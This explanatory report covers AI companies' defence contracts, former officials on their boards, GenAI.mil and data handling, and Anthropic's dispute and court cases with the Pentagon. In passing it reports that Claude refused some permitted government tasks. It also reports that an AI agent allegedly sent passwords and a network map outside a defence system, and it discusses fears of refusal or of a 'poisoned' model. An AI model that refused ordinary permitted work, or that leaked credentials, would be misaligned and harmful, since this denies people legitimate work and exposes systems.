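One of the trust's choices, Chris Liddell, is a former Trump White House official and has a vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that he also sits on the board's safety and risk committee.

Anthropic's advisory council includes more former officials but has less power. Anthropic (2025) named eleven founding members in August 2025, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting Secretary of Defense; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. The members are meant to help Anthropic find national security uses for its models and deepen its partnerships with government. Anthropic also recruited three people from the Biden administration in 2025: Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on technology policy in the White House, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the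 government's AI Safety Institute.

Fontaine is also on the council. As a trustee he helps hold Anthropic to its public mission, and as a council member he helps it work more closely with the government. These roles could clash if a lucrative defence contract conflicted with the mission. He has no shares that would give him a financial reason to favour the contract, but the trust's independence would be more credible if its members did not also help develop the company's business.

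Two other members, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, were commissioners on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission when they joined the council. The commission advises Congress on policy that can affect Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Most of the council's members held no public post when they joined. Federal conflict-of-interest law restricts people because of government jobs they hold or have recently left, so it may barely restrict a company adviser who left government years ago.

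The dates in this table show when a public source last confirmed each post:

| Person | Former post | Present post | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Bosworth | No earlier military service | Chief technology officer of Meta; Army Reserve officer (June 2026) | Advises the Army; may not select vendors |
| Shyam Sankar | No earlier military service | Chief technology officer of Palantir; Army Reserve officer (June 2026) | Same as Bosworth |
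| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Army Reserve officer (June 2026) | Same as Bosworth |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer, OpenAI | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; Army Reserve officer (June 2026) | Same as Bosworth |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counselor, OpenAI (November 2026) | Advises; no board vote |
| Joseph Larson | Head of Project Maven | Head of government, OpenAI; Marine Corps Reserve officer (July 2026) | Manages OpenAI's government work |
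| Richard Fontaine | Member, Defense Policy Board | Trustee, Anthropic's trust (2026) | Helps elect and remove directors |
| Chris Liddell | Trump White House official | Director, Anthropic (October 2026) | One board vote |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Anthropic advisory council (August 2025) | Advises; no board vote |

### Expertise and favouritism

There are good reasons for people to move between government and AI companies. Anthropic has worked with the Department of Energy to test whether its models could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone outside government knows which answers would be dangerous, and Anthropic's advisory council includes two former heads of the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. A vendor can mislead the Army if nobody there has built similar software.

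The need for expertise does not explain why the Army's advisers must be officers. When DefenseScoop asked Miller why they could not advise as civilians, he said that they had wanted to serve in uniform and that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. That may be true, but federal law requires most civilian advisory committees to hold open meetings and keep minutes, which would let outsiders check what the executives recommended. A stronger argument for commissioning them is that few leading technologists would give up their careers and shares for a full-time government job, so the Army must accept some conflict of interest if it wants their help.

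The department has also recruited people from industry for jobs much more directly involved in its spending. In *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren objected to one programme that brings industry experts into acquisitions and another that hires financiers to invest in defence companies. She saw no protections to stop these recruits from serving their own interests. Detachment 201's rules look fairly strict by comparison, because its members may not choose vendors.

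Research on older industries gives some reason to expect favouritism. *Politically connected boards of directors and the allocation of procurement contracts* (2013), by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So, found that after the Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, large American companies with Republican-connected directors gained government contracts, while those with Democratic-connected directors lost them. *The value of the revolving door* (2014), by Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, found that a company's share price rose more than usual when the Department of Defense appointed someone from the company or when the company hired a former official.

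The study of contracts is the stronger evidence, because a rise in share prices shows only that investors expected a benefit, which might have been better management or products that suited the military rather than favours. Neither study concerns AI companies or access to users' data, but together they make it hard to dismiss the worry about procurement as mere suspicion of people who change jobs.

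Anthropic's experience suggests that political connections don't always protect a company. It had recruited officials from both parties for a council, one of whom had run the Department of Defense. Six months after Anthropic announced the council, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

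## Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each agreed to build AI prototypes for the Department of Defense. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. A few years earlier, Google and OpenAI had rules that would have prohibited much of this work.

### From refusing military work to selling it

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, its best-known military project, under which it helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees had objected to the work. In a letter quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), they asked Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google also pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms,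 but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir now supplies its main software.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it deleted those words from its usage policy, saying it wanted to allow projects such as cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It still barred customers from using its models to develop or control weapons when it won its defence contract in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Anthropic began working with Amazon Web Services and Palantir in late 2024 to supply its models to defence and intelligence agencies.

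OpenAI now allows military use except for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes these exceptions to principles the company published in July 2026.

The dates do not show that the contracts caused these changes. OpenAI changed its policy seventeen months before its award, and Google five months before. The companies may have changed their rules to win this kind of business, or because their leaders came to think the changes were right. Either way, a company can rewrite its own policy, so the wording of the contracts matters more than the policies.

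### What a $200 million award is worth

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced that each of the four awards had a "$200M ceiling". The department may spend up to that amount under each agreement but is not obliged to, and it commits the money in stages. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) put the initial commitment to OpenAI at $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling. Its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gave the same figure for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, presumably the company through which xAI signed.

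By March 2026 the total for OpenAI had grown by one dollar, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles procurement records. The department had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The public record may be missing later payments, since the department and the companies have added work to the agreements.

All four awards are "other transaction agreements", a type of contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. The department can sign them quickly and negotiate most of the terms, and it discloses less about them. Poulson explained in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that these agreements do not have to appear on USASpending, the government's main public website for tracking its spending.

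Much of a prototype agreement's value to a company lies in the production contract that may follow. The department can award that contract without inviting other bids if the company won the prototype agreement in competition and the prototype succeeded. On the day of OpenAI's award, for example, the department used this exception to give the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships.

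OpenAI received a larger commitment from a contract that attracted much less attention. HigherGov's record shows that US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. Poulson pointed out that Nakasone, the command's former head, was on OpenAI's board when the company won the contract. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about conflicts of interest. Nakasone was still under the two-year ban on lobbying the department at the time, and there is no evidence that he broke it.

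### Resellers and government versions

The department can also get a model without contracting with its developer. Some staff reach commercial models through Ask Sage, a service the Army uses, and others through data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which had approval for the highest classification level before OpenAI won its own award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Microsoft's own software may also come through another company. DoD CIO's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products, awarded to Dell.

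Anthropic got ahead of its competitors through resale. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, spread through the department because Palantir already had approval for classified work and built Claude into its software. The $200 million agreement was separate, so anyone who looked only at Anthropic's direct contracts would have missed its most important military use.

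The companies also make separate government versions of their products, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. These may differ from the public versions in where they run, what they refuse to do and their training data. Google can supply "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that these systems were cleared for secret and top secret work.

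### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website where its three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added, but ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok did not become available until 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

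A million people had used GenAI.mil within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By July, 1.7 million people had used it and had built more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the department's AI chief. These figures do not measure how much people rely on the site. One official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that it was impossible to build agents there or connect the site to an email inbox. Another official had ordered staff to run all work through AI before bringing it in.

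GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks in February 2026, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. Oracle soon became the eighth (Edwards, 2026). SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI earlier in the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which also said it was unclear which products the deals covered.

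By September, ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, told Vincent that users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he was not a neutral judge, given the ongoing lawsuit with Anthropic. In October the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

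This was the position of the four companies towards the end of 2026:

| Company | Prototype award | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | ChatGPT Mil, since August 2026 | Agreement February 2026; in use in Maven by September |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | July 2025 | Grok, since August 2026 | Agreement announced May 2026; in use in Maven by September |
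| Anthropic | July 2025 | Never added | Claude, mainly through Palantir, until the department stopped using it in 2026 |

### Where the data goes

Suppose an Army logistics officer wants to know which spare parts her unit is about to run out of. She logs in to GenAI.mil, uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT Mil and types a question. The model processes her file and question in a computing environment that the department has approved at "Impact Level 5", its standard for sensitive but unclassified data, and sends back an answer. The department's classified networks must meet the stricter Impact Levels 6 and 7.

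Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps an officer's data within its own environment and that OpenAI doesn't use the data to train its models. Ordinary ChatGPT users have less protection, because OpenAI may train on their chats unless they opt out.

It is less clear who can read what the officer uploaded. The department warns staff that it may monitor what they do on its computers, so she should expect its security staff to have access. Some of the company's employees may have access too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes an amended OpenAI agreement, obtained through a lawsuit, that provides for company engineers to work alongside military units and help them use OpenAI's models. An engineer who does that will probably see some of the unit's data. But a company may know very little about how the military uses its product.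 When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

The promise not to train on government data also has limits. TechRepublic reported that Anthropic planned to work with department teams to fine-tune its models, or train them further, on the department's data. This can be proper if the adjusted model stays inside the government. All four 2025 agreements also allow the department to give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions, and they envisage "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". The published pages do not make clear how much of what a company learns this way may go into the models it sells to other customers.

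A model's answer can also be more sensitive than anything the officer typed. Garrett Lee of Broadcom gave an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model with access to maintenance schedules, supplies, readiness reports and deployment plans could work out which units would be least ready to fight in the next two months, even if no single document said so. A model can combine records about private citizens in the same way if the department gives it access to them.

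Data can also leave the government by accident. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) summarized a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified defence system for about two months. The AI agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit.

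### Whether consumer chats are part of the deals

In all of these flows, the data comes from the government. No published contract, announcement or procurement record gives the Department of Defense access to the chat records of ordinary users. The department does not need those records for the services it is buying, since a model can summarize an officer's spreadsheet without looking up anyone else's conversations.

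If a company trained a model on consumer chats, a copy of that model might contain passages from them, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. But the public version could leak the same passages, and prompting a model to reproduce its training data would be very unlikely to turn up a particular person's conversations.

Of the published terms, those on sharing information come closest to involving users' data. The Intercept found that all four companies had agreed to brief the department on how their models perform, how people might use them and what future models may do. Google also agreed to brief it on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". Companies learn about these tactics partly by looking for hackers and propagandists on their own services, so the briefings could include details from users' accounts. A general description of a hacking method would raise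 few privacy concerns, but a list of names and prompts would raise serious ones, and the Stored Communications Act would still apply to that list.

The department released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. It withheld descriptions of work added to the agreements and the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended agreement. By September 2026 it had not released the documents on classified deployment for the other companies. The redacted text could in principle include terms on users' data, though nothing in the visible text suggests that it does.

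Even the released pages can mislead. One document called for OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates", which would comply with nearly every military request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording in a draft. Neither OpenAI nor the government gave the final text to The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. The clause concerned model behavior, not users' records, but the episode shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish what one of these contracts contains.

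### Whether the money buys influence

If the department spent the full $200 million on OpenAI over two years, the company would receive $100 million a year. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion when it won the award, so those payments would equal about 1% of its revenue. The department actually committed $2 million, which OpenAI was then taking in every two hours or less.

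The sums are also small relative to revenue at Google and Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, of which $100 million is about 0.03%. Poulson cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, just as its dispute with the department became public. $100 million a year would have been about 0.5% of the higher figure. The award could have mattered more to xAI, the smallest of the four. Its new parent, SpaceX, has billions of dollars in government launch contracts, which give it a stronger reason than the other companies have to stay on good terms with the department.

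Few companies would change how they treat their users for 1% of their revenue. But these companies may want things from the government that are worth far more than the contracts. In September 2025 GSA (2025), the agency that buys for much of the government, announced that xAI would offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per organization. Anthropic had made a similar offer for $1. The companies plainly weren't seeking immediate income at those prices, which suggests that they do want something worth more.

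One explanation is ordinary commerce, in which a company may charge almost nothing until staff depend on its product and then raise the price. Anthropic's next deal with GSA, in October 2026, fits this because it charged agencies by usage, at a 40% discount. Security approvals also take time to get and keep out competitors who lack them. Palantir's approvals gave Anthropic this kind of lead on classified systems until the department removed Claude for reasons that had little to do with price or quality.

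Another explanation is that the companies want a say in policy. Under the 2025 agreements, they advise the department on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. This gives them influence over the government, though critics usually worry about the government's influence over them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. The department may not be well equipped to check their advice. Its AI office did not fully explain to DefenseScoop how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has recommended that the department systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases.

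The government also gains influence over the companies by setting conditions on what it buys. In October 2026 the department issued standard contract language to enforce the Trump administration's demand for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). White House guidance tells agencies to write contracts they can cancel if a supplier refuses to fix violations. A company could meet such demands in its government version alone, but changing the model everyone uses might be cheaper.

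The government's goodwill may matter most, since the government can restrict a model's export or ask a company to delay its release, and both happened in June 2026. It is also the hardest motive to prove, because a company that complies to stay in favour can give another reason. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of what happens when a company loses that goodwill. Anthropic lost its defence business, yet about 500 federal, state and local bodies were using Claude by October 2026, according to the company's figures in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Weekly use of its government version had grown about eightfold since February, when the dispute came to a head. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might not have withstood the same dispute.

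## Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use" and its exclusion from defence systems

In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense asked the company to accept a new contract term that would let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Judge Rita Lin later set out what followed, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

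The department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 under a usage policy written for it. That policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

### The two limits

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the government can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans, which a model could combine. He added that Claude might collect more information about Americans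 than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered Claude too unreliable for a task in which mistakes could be so grave.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. This made it harder to give Anthropic an exception, because every other supplier could then ask for one.

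The private talks stayed polite. The two sides exchanged draft wording into March, and Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. The public argument, however, was growing sharper. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

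### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

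Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of Defense and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

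The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

### Claude's continued use by the military

The department kept using Claude after the talks failed. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic had to keep supplying Claude in the meantime, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was contradicting itself by demanding Claude for its own use while forbidding its contractors to use it.

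The United States went to war with Iran within days of the breakdown. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that the military was using AI in the war, with humans making the final decisions. Little is public about which operations involved Claude. Amodei did not know whether the military had used it in the airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, but he told Bloomberg that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits. Those limits allowed many uses in warfare, provided that people made the decisions to kill.

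In April Anthropic offered a newer model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA had begun deploying it, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just designated Anthropic a risk. The department first told reporters in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is that if the military accepts a supplier's limits, a private company can prevent it from doing something that the country's elected representatives have chosen to allow. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei, and Congress can ban mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if they ought to be illegal.

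Those limits could also interfere with a commander's decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, a commander under attack should not have to call a supplier before doing something lawful. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

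The government also worried about becoming dependent on Anthropic. If the military built an air-defence system that used Claude to sort radar signals, Anthropic's training would shape what Claude and its later versions refused to do. If a new version treated the task as autonomous warfare and refused, people could die before anyone understood why. Testing might not reveal the problem, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers. A supplier may also add limits once a customer relies on it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

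Anthropic denies that it wanted a say in military operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on its knowledge of its own product. A product can be unfit for a lawful use, and its maker is often the first to know. On surveillance, Anthropic argues that obeying the law is too low a standard until the law catches up with the technology. In both cases the company was declining to sell something, as companies routinely do, and the department had other suppliers.

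This last point is strong, but it depends on other suppliers not refusing too. If every leading AI company insisted on Anthropic's limits, the companies would together decide what the military could do with the best models. The democratic objection would then be much more serious, particularly for surveillance, where Anthropic's position is partly a view about what the law should be.

However, the government's case justifies replacing Anthropic much better than it justifies the rest of what Trump and Hegseth did. Anthropic never disputed that the department could choose another supplier. The worry about dependence may also justify keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, since the department could otherwise rely on it indirectly. It does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

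### The two legal bases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company received both notices on 4 March.

One was section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that foreign suppliers could tamper with military technology. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that this is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The law gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business.

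The other was section 4713 of the title on public contracts, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) quotes its broader wording, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The law firm warns that, depending on their contracts, government contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop if the department tells them to.

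Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed a case there on 9 March. The same day, it challenged the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February in a federal trial court in California.

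### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She left the department free to stop buying from the company.

She relied mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

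Lin cited the officials' own words as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael completed the memorandum on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

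The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years. During that time, the department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and it recorded no supply-chain concern until the argument became public. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. If so, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the department's terms, yet Hegseth's ultimatum would have let the company avoid the consequences by accepting them.

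Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version must first pass testing by the department and cloud providers. The government then dropped this argument and claimed instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing.

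She also ruled that:

- Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted, especially since it could have corrected the mistake about its technology.
- Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms.
- The department broke its own rules, under which the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
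- Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, as the government conceded.

Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Her example of the Defense Production Act is weaker than she suggests. Claude could have been essential even if its supplier was unreliable, and the more the military needed Claude, the more that unreliability would matter. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. This is stronger evidence for Lin's view, because a deal would have done nothing to prevent secret tampering.

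Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government meanwhile told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's decision did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were separate actions under different laws.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

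The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

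On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Rao joined. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He also noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure how the model would perform.

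Lin's account of similar incidents is less alarming. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because staff there were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection. Katsas's point about training still holds, however. Anthropic may be unable to change a model that the department has installed, but it still shapes what the next one will refuse.

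The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from Anthropic's later petition, that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, the government does not have to show that a supplier intends harm, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected but saw "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. It excused the lack of advance notice because war was imminent and Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards. It also held that an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume this about the other designation, reasoning that even a determined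 official might change his mind with better information.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

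The two courts contradict each other about motive, but not necessarily about sabotage, because the laws use different words. In the majority's favour, Hegseth imposed "any lawful use" on all suppliers in January, before most of the public argument, so the department had a reason to drop Anthropic that was unrelated to its speech. Lin's explanation accounts for more of what happened next, including the officials' language and the ban on unrelated business. The department would probably have replaced Anthropic over the contract term alone, but it is much less clear that it would have labelled a less outspoken company a security threat.

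Henderson's concern about the law's breadth is also reasonable. Every AI developer trains its models and therefore "controls" them in the majority's sense. A secretary must still find a risk to national security, but if courts readily accept such findings, he could use the law against almost any AI supplier that resists his terms.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no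 legal question of broad importance.

Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so the section 4713 designation remained in force.

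### The June withdrawal

In June 2026 the government put pressure on Anthropic in a second way, when the Department of Commerce's export order led the company to withdraw two of its most advanced models until 1 July. Every customer lost access to those models, whereas the supply-chain designations had not affected ordinary customers' access to Claude. Anthropic complied with the order at once, although it had fought the designations in court. The order came from a different department under a different law, so its timing does not prove that Commerce was punishing the company for its earlier refusal. The episode does show that a company can win in court against one part of the government and still be vulnerable to another.

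### The price of refusal

If any of the former officials on Anthropic's advisory council pressed the company to accept the department's terms, they failed, and the department resorted to public threats. This counts against the idea that hiring such people gives the government control of a company. It doesn't show that their influence is always weak, because when an official quietly persuades a company to agree, the government has no need for an ultimatum and the company has no reason to sue.

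Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own estimates, made in support of its case. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

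Because Anthropic earned little from direct government contracts, most of the danger came from Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with it. The ban had no legal basis, but it did damage before Lin blocked it because law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The government argued that the company could not have suffered much because its revenue and valuation had since risen. Lin replied that the growth came after she had blocked the measures. But the section 4713 designation was in force during that growth, which suggests that Anthropic could withstand losing defence work as long as the wider ban did not return.

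Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated like Anthropic without warning, and she concluded that the government had meant to make a public example of the company. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company that now accepts "any lawful use" sincerely agrees with it or decided that it could not survive the same punishment for refusing.

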